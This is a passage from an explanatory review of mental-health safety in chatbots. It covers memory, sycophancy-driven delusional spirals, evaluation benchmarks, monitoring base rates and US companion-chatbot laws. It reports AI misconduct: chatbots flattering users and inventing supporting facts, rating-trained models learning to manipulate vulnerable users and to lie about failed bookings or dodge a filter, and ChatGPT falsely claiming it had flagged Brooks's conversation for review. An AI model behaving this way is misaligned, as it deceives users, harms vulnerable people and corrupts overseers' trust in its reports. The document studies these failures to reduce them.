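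Expiry dates are a more selective option. A complaint could lapse after a few weeks unless the user repeats it, while a bereavement should stay until the user removes it. These studies didn't compare different expiry periods, so developers have little guidance beyond common sense. When they are unsure, letting a complaint lapse seems better, because the user can easily repeat it but may never learn that an old one is still affecting the advice she gets.

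### Keeping safety information separate

Notes about suicide risk need different rules from notes about preferences. If someone asks for help finding a new home for their dog, a search for similar text probably won't retrieve a note about suicidal thoughts, even though giving away a pet can be a warning sign. But the chatbot shouldn't bring up that note in a conversation about holiday plans.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, not for general memory or personalisation. In OpenAI's own tests of risks spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safety results improved by 39–52%.

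This is probably the best arrangement for a general assistant, because the chatbot neither forgets a crisis nor brings it up all the time. But a mistaken safety note could make the chatbot treat a novelist as a patient for weeks. People may also disclose less if they suspect that the product keeps notes on them, so companies should explain what the notes contain and how long they last. The time limit is a compromise, since an old suicide attempt remains relevant long after most other information is out of date.

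Even with a separate record of the crisis, the chatbot has to decide when to mention it. Min and colleagues point out that asking about a past crisis could help prevent a relapse, but could also be an unwanted reminder. The simplest approach is to ask the person, before the conversation about the crisis ends, whether they would like the chatbot to check in next time. If they say no, it can help with Thursday's cover letter without mentioning Monday's crisis, unless something they write suggests they are in danger again.

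## Deciding how far the chatbot adapts to the user

Even a chatbot that saves no notes adapts to its users. Its behaviour can change because of a user's messages or because the company has trained it on users' reactions. Some of this adaptation is welcome, such as replying in Spanish to someone who writes in Spanish, but it becomes a problem when the user's opinions start to determine the chatbot's advice.

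### How one piece of bad advice becomes a pattern

Suppose two of a woman's friends haven't replied to her since Sunday, and she tells a chatbot that her friends are dropping her. The chatbot agrees that this must hurt and suggests that she stop making all the effort, so she cancels Friday's dinner. On Saturday she returns to the same conversation and writes that nobody even asked where she was.

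The chatbot's earlier advice is still in the context window, and a model trained to continue text tends to produce more like it. It treats her friends' silence as further proof that they have rejected her, although they may have taken her cancellation at face value. A week later, the conversation contains dozens of messages that assume the rejection, all based on two unanswered texts.

The second route is training. The user gives the first reply a thumbs-up a minute after reading it, long before the advice has done her any harm. If the company trains its next version on such ratings, replies like that one become slightly more likely for everyone. One rating hardly matters, but if people generally rate agreement above tactful doubt, millions of ratings will train the model to agree.

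A chatbot can adapt to a user within minutes during a conversation, and this affects only that person. Adaptation through training is slower, but it reaches people who never asked for agreement and lasts until the company changes the model again. The two also reinforce each other, since a model trained to please more readily adopts a user's framing.

### How a rational user becomes sure of something false

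It is tempting to blame the user for being gullible. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model in which the user draws the right conclusions from what she hears and can still end up badly wrong. Their example is a person with doubts about vaccines. The same steps apply to a woman who wonders whether her new antidepressant is dangerous, when it is in fact safe. Each round of the conversation goes like this:

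1. She voices an opinion that reflects how sure she is. If she is 60% sure that the drug is dangerous, she voices worry 60% of the time and confidence in the drug 40% of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two relevant facts. Because the drug is safe, each has a 60% chance of pointing to safety and a 40% chance of pointing to danger, like a report of a bad reaction.
3. The chatbot mentions one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
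4. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot picked impartially.

Under Bayes' rule, a fact changes the odds of a belief according to how much likelier that fact would be if the belief were true. A worrying fact turns up 60% of the time if the drug is dangerous and 40% of the time if it is safe, so

$$\text{new odds of danger} = \text{old odds of danger} \times \frac{0.6}{0.4}$$

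The user starts out 50% sure that the drug is dangerous. Each worrying reply multiplies her odds by 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. One worrying reply makes her 60% sure, a second 69% and a third 77%. Once she has had twelve more worrying replies than reassuring ones, she is more than 99% sure, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

The chance that the next reply will be worrying depends on the chatbot. These figures follow from the paper's settings, for chatbots that are sycophantic all the time or not at all:

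| Worrying replies minus reassuring ones | How sure she is of danger | Next reply worrying: impartial chatbot | Next reply worrying: sycophantic, true facts only | Next reply worrying: sycophantic, may invent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| 3 | 77% | 40% | 53% | 77% |
| 6 | 92% | 40% | 60% | 92% |

An impartial chatbot gives mostly reassuring replies however worried the user is, so her belief keeps returning toward the truth. She ever reaches 99% confidence in the danger in fewer than 1% of these conversations. A chatbot that always flatters her and may invent facts makes her certain of the danger in half of conversations and certain of safety in the other half. Its rule favours neither answer. It strengthens whichever belief she expresses, and her next message then reflects that stronger belief.

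Restricting the chatbot to true facts helps but doesn't solve the problem. The chatbot chooses between two facts, each with a 40% chance of being worrying. When the user voices worry, it offers a worrying fact unless both are reassuring, so she gets one 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When she voices confidence, it offers a worrying fact only if both are worrying, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²). If she is 50% sure of the danger, these average out to 40%, the same as for an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than about 71% sure, most replies are worrying and tend to push her further. Three unlucky but true replies at the start are enough to get her there.

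Chandra and colleagues then modelled a user who has been warned about sycophancy. She knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often this one is sycophantic, so she estimates that frequency as well as the danger of the drug. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. This is because a chatbot in that range also passes on real information, and she can't tell which replies to discount. When more of the replies were sycophantic, she could detect the pattern and stop trusting the chatbot. Selectively chosen facts misled her more than invented ones did, probably because the selection is harder to detect.

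The risk that remains after an accurate warning has to be small, however. If the user starts at even odds and understands the chatbot correctly, a standard result in probability caps her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in a falsehood at about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought equally likely. But even an increase well below 1% would matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Real warnings are also much vaguer than the one in the model, and Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people noticed the flattery and liked it.

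A critic would challenge several of the assumptions. The unwarned user is "ideal" only in that she calculates correctly, since she is wrong about where her evidence comes from. She hears only from the chatbot, whereas a real patient could ask a pharmacist. She also treats every reply as independent evidence, while a sensible person would notice that the chatbot had mentioned the same bad reaction four times.

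The starting point of 50% also matters. Someone who gave a belief one chance in a thousand would need 29 more supporting replies than opposing ones to reach 99%, and would rarely voice the belief at all. The model is therefore better at explaining how a chatbot could strengthen a suspicion that a person already takes seriously than how anyone comes to believe something bizarre. The follow-up paper *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds the user's own biases and love of flattery, which makes the model less tidy but its user more like a real person.

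### The loop in real conversations

This loop is hard to find in real life because people might have reached the same beliefs without a chatbot. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. The team then estimated how much each of these messages raised the odds of later ones.

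A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's messages had a weaker but somewhat longer-lasting effect on the user. The largest cumulative effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones, which on average roughly tripled the odds that a reply would endorse a delusion. A statistical model with influence in both directions fit the chat logs much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user.

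This is good evidence of a pattern, but weaker evidence of its cause. If a user spends a week on one theory, the conversation will contain runs of delusional messages from both the user and the chatbot, whichever is influencing the other. Many of the 19 users came from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, so the sample can't show how common such conversations are.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that the chatbots in its logs restated the user's ideas in 36.3% of their messages and credited the user with some grand significance in 37.5%. Therapists also restate what clients tell them, but these chatbots commonly went on to extend the idea and tell the user how important it was.

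### SIM-VAIL

Researchers can use simulated users to follow such escalation turn by turn without putting anyone at risk. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called SIM-VAIL, which combines five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with six aims, such as getting permission for something risky, to create 30 users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, in conversations of up to ten turns. A model judge scored every turn from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

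Risk generally rose as the conversations went on, most steeply when the user showed signs of mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe. Others got worse gradually or right after the first turn, and some got worse and then recovered. A single score for the whole conversation would not distinguish a chatbot that corrects itself from one that is still getting worse.

The name refers to loops in which ordinary kindness worsens a particular illness. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks whether a door handle could have contaminated them, and the chatbot reassures them. The reassurance brings brief relief, which teaches them to ask again. Reassurance wouldn't harm most people, but a chatbot that gives each user what seems to comfort them will get this case wrong.

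The test itself probably caused some of the rise in risk. The model playing the user was told to probe for failures, so it may have pushed harder with every turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all the users and was also rated the safest chatbot, although a judge from another company gave very similar scores. Grok 4 was rated the least safe. Apart from the Grok models, the newer chatbots tested were safer than the older ones, but all nine are now old.

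Weilnhammer and colleagues also warn that reducing one kind of harm could increase another. That is plausible, since a chatbot trained to avoid dependence might respond coldly, but they didn't test any remedy. In their data, the risks mostly rose and fell together. One overall dimension accounted for 62.4% of the variation in scores, and the next, which separated different kinds of harm, accounted for 8.5%.

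### Three weeks of agreeable advice

Most users will never develop a delusion, but sycophancy may affect them in smaller ways. The best evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where agreeing with the user could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

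People who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral version. Their preference for advice from friends and family over advice from the chatbot was also 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale. Both effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The sycophantic chatbot didn't reduce the time people spent with others, their intellectual humility, or how understood they felt by other people.

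People felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, but the difference was only 0.13 points with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 0.56 with the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends, who get tired and sometimes disagree. The statistics fit that explanation but don't prove it, and three weeks is too short to tell whether the effect grows or fades.

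The chatbots kept no memory between sessions, so these effects didn't depend on one long conversation or on saved notes. They also weren't concentrated among people with few friends.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% said they most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that chose which model to release based on users' preferences would probably release the sycophantic version, even though it made people slightly less satisfied with their friends.

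### What happens when companies train on ratings

An older experiment shows how such training could go badly wrong. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In the therapy conversations, some users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and rated the model highly for supporting them. Although the model had already had ordinary safety training, within a few rounds it was encouraging the harmful behavior.

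It learned to do this even when only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, while still giving the others appropriate advice. Suppose 98 users out of 100 reward honest advice and two reward encouragement. A model that gives everyone honest advice gets 98 thumbs-up, one that encourages everyone gets two, and one that can tell the users apart gets all 100. Nobody has to design the training to target vulnerable people, because it rewards any difference in treatment that raises the total.

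Such a model is hard to detect with standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. It scored about as well on them as before, since they rarely include the kind of user it has learned to treat differently. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in a flight-booking task, this filter stopped the model from lying to hide failed bookings, and the model learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

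The users were simulated, and the susceptible ones usually had backgrounds that hinted they were gullible, although the result held without that hint. No company is known to have trained a model this aggressively on ratings alone. The experiment shows a possible mechanism in small, old models but does not estimate how often it occurs.

A milder version happened in public after OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main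 reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI also wrote that users' saved memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The later experiments with memory profiles had similarly mixed results. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use develops over time.

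Before the release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but it did well on the standard tests and the users who tried it liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the company sided with the users and released the model. This is OpenAI's account of its own error, and outsiders can't check how much each change contributed. The account is consistent with what Ibrahim and colleagues found a year later about which style people choose.

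### Allan Brooks

The problem continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. According to Nolan (2025), Brooks had no history of mental illness. The conversation took about 300 hours over three weeks and ran to more than a million words.

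Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) recounts that ChatGPT told Brooks he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to alert government agencies. It treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die. Each claim made the one before seem more important, so by the end, doubting the mathematics would have meant abandoning a mission to save the world.

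Adler also ran some of OpenAI's classifiers, programs that label messages automatically, on parts of the conversation. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that in one 200-message sample, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed unwavering agreement with Brooks. OpenAI had helped develop these tools and published them two months before the conversation, but hadn't committed to using them.

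Brooks got out with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini. When he then told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know, it replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review as a serious incident, which it had no ability to do. He wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, and one reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

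This case shows that a widely used chatbot could reinforce a delusion for weeks in a man with no known illness, and that existing tools could have detected it. It can't show how often this happens or what Brooks would have believed without ChatGPT. It is also a selected case, because people whose chatbot talked them out of a grand theory on the first day have no million-word transcript to share.

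Claims in a lawsuit are still weaker evidence until a court has examined them. In July 2026, Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI over conversations from before the April update. He alleges in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) that GPT-4o reinforced his belief that he was Jesus and encouraged him before a suicide attempt in March 2025. He also alleges that the company used stored details about his mental state to keep him engaged. Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its models encourage users to seek real-world help. A court would need the company's internal records to test the claim about stored details.

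### Remedies for long conversations

Adler suggests that chatbots should nudge people to end long conversations and start new ones. This may help because a new conversation removes the chatbot's own earlier messages, which Mehta and colleagues found had the largest accumulated influence. It would also stop persona drift from carrying over. Brooks's experience fits this too, though it is one anecdote. Gemini, which hadn't spent three weeks building the theory with him, helped him escape it.

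Still, a fresh conversation doesn't change what the user believes, and saved notes may bring back the old framing. Starting again can help when a chatbot's replies have become worse during a conversation, but not when it was trained to agree from the first message. Ibrahim and colleagues started every conversation afresh and still found effects. Mehta's estimates suggest that continuing the same conversation could also work. The influence of one delusional message on the chatbot's later replies halved about every 2.5 replies, so only about 6% would remain after ten sound replies, though it is difficult to get the chatbot to write the first few.

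OpenAI told Nolan that ChatGPT now encourages breaks during long sessions. These reminders are easy to add and probably harmless, and someone who is becoming manic badly needs sleep. But a man who thinks the world depends on him is unlikely to stop because of a reminder he can dismiss with one tap, and the company gave no figures on how many people take the breaks or what they do next.

A second model could monitor the conversation and intervene. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes one that checks each message and reply for signs of unhealthy attachment, using the whole preceding conversation as context. This feasibility study shows that a model can recognise such signs, but not that users do better as a result. Adler's results with the classifiers are also encouraging for this purpose. A separate checker has the advantage of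 not having spent hours generating replies that go along with the user.

The checker has weaknesses too. Small models were unreliable at checking for delusions in the tests by Aquilina and colleagues, and the filter that Williams and colleagues tried was poor at spotting subtle steering. The company also has to decide what happens after a warning. If the checker only logs the warning, the user still gets the original reply. It would be better for the checker to withhold that reply and have the main model write another that at least reconsiders the user's claim.

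Developers can also stop rewarding agreement during training. Rewarding disagreement instead could produce a chatbot that always objects, which would be no more informative than one that always agrees, and would be cruel to someone who has correctly concluded that her partner is dangerous. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, the safe chatbot is the impartial one, which chooses facts without regard to what the user has just said. Developers can aim for this impartiality by rewarding replies that reach the same conclusion whichever side the user takes.

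This approach has the most evidence, though it is indirect. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes SpiralBench, a test that runs 20-turn conversations with a simulated user, in which GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports on a simulation by two universities in which a newer ChatGPT model and Claude slowed the user's delusions, while Grok and Gemini encouraged them. Companies change many things between models, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of a particular reward, but they do show that the higher levels of sycophancy are avoidable.

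Developers should therefore fix the training first and use the other measures as backup. Letting users choose a personality is a poor substitute, since most people in Ibrahim's experiment chose the one that agreed with them. A randomised trial of breaks or fresh conversations would be easy to run, because a company could vary the reminders and ask people a month later how they were doing.

### What can adapt safely

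A chatbot still needs to adapt to its users, because many of the people it could help will stop using it if it treats everyone alike. A teenager may stop reading a reply written like a hospital leaflet, and a man whose wife has just died may find jokes unbearable. People also differ in how directly they want to talk about suicide or family conflict.

Culture affects the content of good advice as well as its tone. Suppose a 26-year-old woman lives with her parents, as nearly everyone she knows does until marriage, and fights with her father about money. "Move out and set boundaries" is poor advice if moving out would cut her off from her whole family. A chatbot can adapt to these facts about her life without adopting her view that her father is to blame for everything.

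Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three versions of their chatbot the same instructions on tone and conversational style and changed only how it responded to people's views. So a developer can vary how much a chatbot agrees with people separately from its tone, at least through instructions. But people felt less understood by the neutral version, which suggests that some of what they experience as warmth is agreement. Ibrahim and two of her colleagues had already found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Developers who adjust a chatbot's warmth therefore need to check whether its advice has changed too.

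For the woman whose friends haven't replied since Sunday, a chatbot can write in her language, avoid telling her to "reach out" because she hates hearing it, and be gentle because she has had a bad week. It should still mention that two people not answering their phones is weak evidence of anything. If one of those friends wrote in about the same silence, the chatbot might use quite different words, but it should interpret the silence the same way.

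## Testing before release, monitoring afterwards and legal duties

After making these choices, a developer still has to find out whether the chatbot behaves as intended. A claim that it passed a safety test may be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how long the test conversations were, who graded them and whether the testers used the product that people download. A school or parent judging a chatbot should ask about the same things.

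### What each kind of test can find

The quickest test is to send the chatbot one message and grade the reply. Software can do this thousands of times in an afternoon, and it works well for catching a missing referral, a wrong crisis number or obviously dangerous information. It also shows whether the first reply contains a question, but not how the chatbot responds to the user's answer.

Testers need a whole conversation, usually with a simulated user, to find out whether a chatbot asks about danger and keeps trying after one refusal. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical test, in which one model plays users whose profiles clinicians helped to write, a model judge grades each conversation, and software combines the grades into a rating of the chatbot. The first version covers only suicide risk. SIM-VAIL graded every turn, which also shows whether the chatbot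 recovers from a mistake.

Testing a single conversation can't show whether a bad note saved in the chatbot's memory will lead to bad advice six weeks later. Testers can simulate many sessions in a row (Min and colleagues simulated 60), or they can write the notes themselves and start from there, as PersistBench did. Writing the notes takes much less work, but the product might never have produced them itself. Either way, testers should repeat the last conversation without the notes to tell which mistakes came from memory.

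Clinicians can also write the user's messages in advance or play the user live. They are good at imitating the hints that real patients give, and when playing live they can react if the chatbot says something odd. Their time is expensive, so these tests tend to be small or limited to short conversations.

Only real conversations show how often a failure happens in ordinary use. But logs of these conversations rarely record what happened to the person afterwards, and reading them invades that person's privacy.

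| Test | Missing referral | Missing question | Error that builds up over weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | Yes | Only in the first reply | No |
| Simulated user, one conversation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simulated user, weeks of memory | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the notes are realistic |
| Clinician-led conversation | Yes | Yes, even after subtle hints | Rarely |
| Real use | Yes | Yes, if reviewers look for it | Yes, if the company can link a person's conversations |

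These tests also differ in whether they examine the model alone or the finished app. Liao and colleagues point out that earlier mental health benchmarks tested models directly, without the instructions and other layers that a company adds to its product. Such tests suit a developer who is choosing a model, but a parent needs a test of the app.

Published tests lose value over time because developers can train a model on the questions. *K-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated mental health conversations, protects its test material for this reason. The leading models consistently assessed several kinds of risk, while weaker ones repeatedly failed to explore risk.

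A developer could reasonably run single-message tests on every new version and simulated conversations before every release. Clinicians could then read the worst transcripts. The developer would still need to check real use after release.

### Checking the graders

Large tests depend on AI models to rate the conversations, so the accuracy of those ratings has to be tested too. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) did this for VERA-MH, using 90 simulated conversations between ten user profiles and GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot it came from.

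The clinicians rated each conversation on five points: whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of AI. Each rating was "best practice", "suboptimal" or "high potential for harm", or "not relevant" if the user showed no risk. One serious mistake was enough for a rating of "high potential for harm".

To measure agreement, the team used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

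$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the rate at which raters disagreed and $D_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Pairs of clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, or 17.0%. If they had assigned the same mix of ratings at random, they would have disagreed about 72.2% of the time. That gives 1 − 0.170/0.722, or about 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

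GPT-4o, acting as the judge, had an agreement score of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority view, and three other model judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82. Matching a majority is easier than matching one person because a vote removes some individual errors. But overall agreement stayed at 0.76 when the team counted GPT-4o as another rater, so a model judge can evidently apply this rubric about as consistently as a clinician.

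A judge's ability to catch the worst failures matters more than its overall agreement with clinicians. Depending on the model, the judges missed 15.1% to 22.6% of the cases in which most clinicians saw a high potential for harm. A company that relied on one of these judges to confirm that its chatbot had no serious failures would be too confident.

GPT-4o gave half of the conversations the worst rating for confirming risk, because the chatbot had not established whether the user was suicidal or in danger. It gave only 12.2% the worst rating for lacking a valid 24-hour crisis resource. The chatbots in this study are now old, but a test that checked only for referrals would have missed their most common serious failure.

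The simulated users were less convincing than the judges. Clinicians rated the realism of the users' communication at a median of 3 out of 5, and some found the users repetitive. The team had told the model how openly each user should disclose suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings of openness matched that instruction only 36.5% of the time. This is a weakness because people who only hint at suicide are the hardest to recognise. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test. Bentley and colleagues warn against treating the test as a certification.

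Even a well-checked AI judge will eventually become unavailable. In *CARE-MH*, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) re-ran three older mental health benchmarks. For one of them, developers had withdrawn the original judges, so the team had newer models grade the same replies. GPT-4.1 gave lower scores than GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave lower scores than Gemini Pro. Scores for empathy and active listening fell the most, while safety scores changed less. A chatbot's empathy score could therefore drop just because the judge was replaced.

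A stricter judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Companies should record which version of a judge they used and, when they change versions, have the new one re-grade some old transcripts.

Rankings were more consistent than scores in CARE-MH, although benchmarks sometimes gave different results because they defined similar measures differently. All three groups of judges ranked one set of answers in the same order, with the human-written answers last. This doesn't show that people are worse at giving support, since shared preferences can lead judges to agree.

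mPACT, which came out in May 2026, avoids model judges altogether. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and the developers tested six models. Trained clinicians then scored every reply, as the technology news site GeekWire reports, and could record helpful and harmful behaviour in the same one.

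Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest overall on handling suicide risk. GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm but wasn't always proactive enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well with obvious signs of danger but worse with early ones. All the models did worst on eating disorders, where users tend to describe the problem as dieting or discipline. One model complimented a user on a habit that a clinician would have recognised as a symptom. Newer models have since replaced all three.

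AI laboratories pay mpathic, the Seattle company that made mPACT, to test their models. The company describes itself as working "directly with leading AI labs" (mpathic, 2026). This financial interest could bias its results in either direction, since finding problems creates demand for its services but very harsh results could offend its clients. Clinicians' scores also need checking, because the three clinicians in the VERA-MH study were split on about a quarter of the ratings.

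### How many conversations are enough

Suppose a chatbot gets through 60 test conversations without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of that is $(1-p)^{60}$. At a failure rate of 4.9%, the chance is still 5%, so by the usual statistical standard the test can't rule out a failure rate of about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives a quick estimate of the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out.

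| Conversations with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 60 | About 5% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% |

Sixty test conversations is a realistic number, since MIRROR-Eval ran that many with each chatbot at each stage of risk. An estimated 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a chatbot failed 5% of that many people, it would fail 60,000 a week.

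The calculation also assumes that the 60 conversations are independent and resemble real use. If testers run ten profiles six times each, they may never see a failure that affects only teenagers who write in slang. Repeated runs help find random failures, but testers need a wider range of users to find this one. An imperfect judge weakens the result further. If the judge catches 80% of serious failures and finds none in 60 conversations, a true failure rate of about 6% is still plausible.

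Tests built around deliberately difficult users err the other way and overstate how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

### Monitoring real conversations

After release, a company can run a detector over its conversations to flag those that may involve suicidal planning. Suppose it checks a million conversations, of which 0.15% involve such planning. (This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% was for people in a week, not conversations.) The detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of the real cases, and 99% specificity, meaning it leaves 99% of the other conversations unflagged.

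| | Suicidal planning | No suicidal planning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| No alert | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the alerts (1,350 of 11,335) are correct. The detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, but these outnumber real cases 666 to 1.

The detector is still useful, because an alert raises the chance of suicidal planning from 0.15% to 12%. Whether that is high enough depends on what the alert triggers. In the earlier example about asking questions, a direct question was worthwhile once the chance of a crisis exceeded 1.25%, so by that standard the chatbot should ask after every alert. Sending the police would be harder to justify, because about seven in eight visits would be to people who weren't planning suicide, including novelists, nurses and people writing about a crisis they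 had survived years earlier.

Automatic responses should therefore be gentle and stay inside the conversation. A trained person should review each alert before anyone outside the conversation is notified, as in ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature. At five minutes per alert, reviewing all 11,335 would take about 945 hours, or a week's work for 24 people. Some alerts would concern people in immediate danger, so reviewers would need to see the most urgent ones first.

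A stricter detector would reduce the workload but miss more people. If it had 99.9% specificity and 70% sensitivity, half of its alerts would be right, but it would miss 450 real cases instead of 150.

Delays already occur in a product for teenagers. Klein (2026) writes in *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* that researchers found the chatbot did not report unsafe conversations to parents in time. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that a watchdog group judged the product an "unacceptable risk" to children. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, the consultant and blogger Brinsa describes a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. The test is too small to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that the feature can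 fail.

Human review also reduces users' privacy. In the example, reviewers would read 9,985 conversations in which nobody was planning suicide, many of them painfully personal. To limit the intrusion, a company can show reviewers only the relevant passage and hide the person's name until they confirm a danger. It should also tell users beforehand that someone may read what they write.

Stored conversations are also a risk because a company's records can pass to a new owner. Brinsa writes that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories, on terms that would not require asking users for permission again. This is one blogger's account of bankruptcy papers and needs confirmation. Companies can reduce the risk by deleting conversations they no longer need for safety or for the user.

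The cases a detector misses are the hardest to measure. Only about one in 6,600 conversations without an alert involves suicidal planning. A company that reviews only its alerts will never find these cases and could easily conclude that there are none. It would have to read a random sample of tens of thousands of the other conversations to find even a few. Reading conversations that the detector almost flagged is more efficient, but it won't find people who gave no obvious sign.

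### What California and New York require

The US states of New York and California were the first to pass laws on companion chatbots. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces the text that New York enacted in May 2025. California's governor signed SB 243 that October, and LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) has the final version. Both laws are now in force.

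| | California, SB 243 | New York, Article 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | An AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several interactions | A system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past sessions or preferences, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters |
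| Exclusions | Bots used only for customer service, business operations, internal research, technical help or certain productivity work; game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct; simple voice-assistant speakers | Systems used only for customer service or a company's internal work; systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance |
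| Crisis protocol | Must prevent content about suicide or self-harm and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service; the company must publish details | Must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to a crisis service |
| Reminders | A notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled; for known minors, also a reminder every three hours to take a break | A notice to every user that they aren't talking to a human, when they start (once a day is enough) and every three hours |
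| Reports | Every year from July 2027, on the number of referrals and the protocols in use | None |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, while New York's depends more on what its maker designed and marketed it for. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), California's definition probably covers some general assistants. In New York, the maker of a general assistant could argue that it designed and marketed the product for work.

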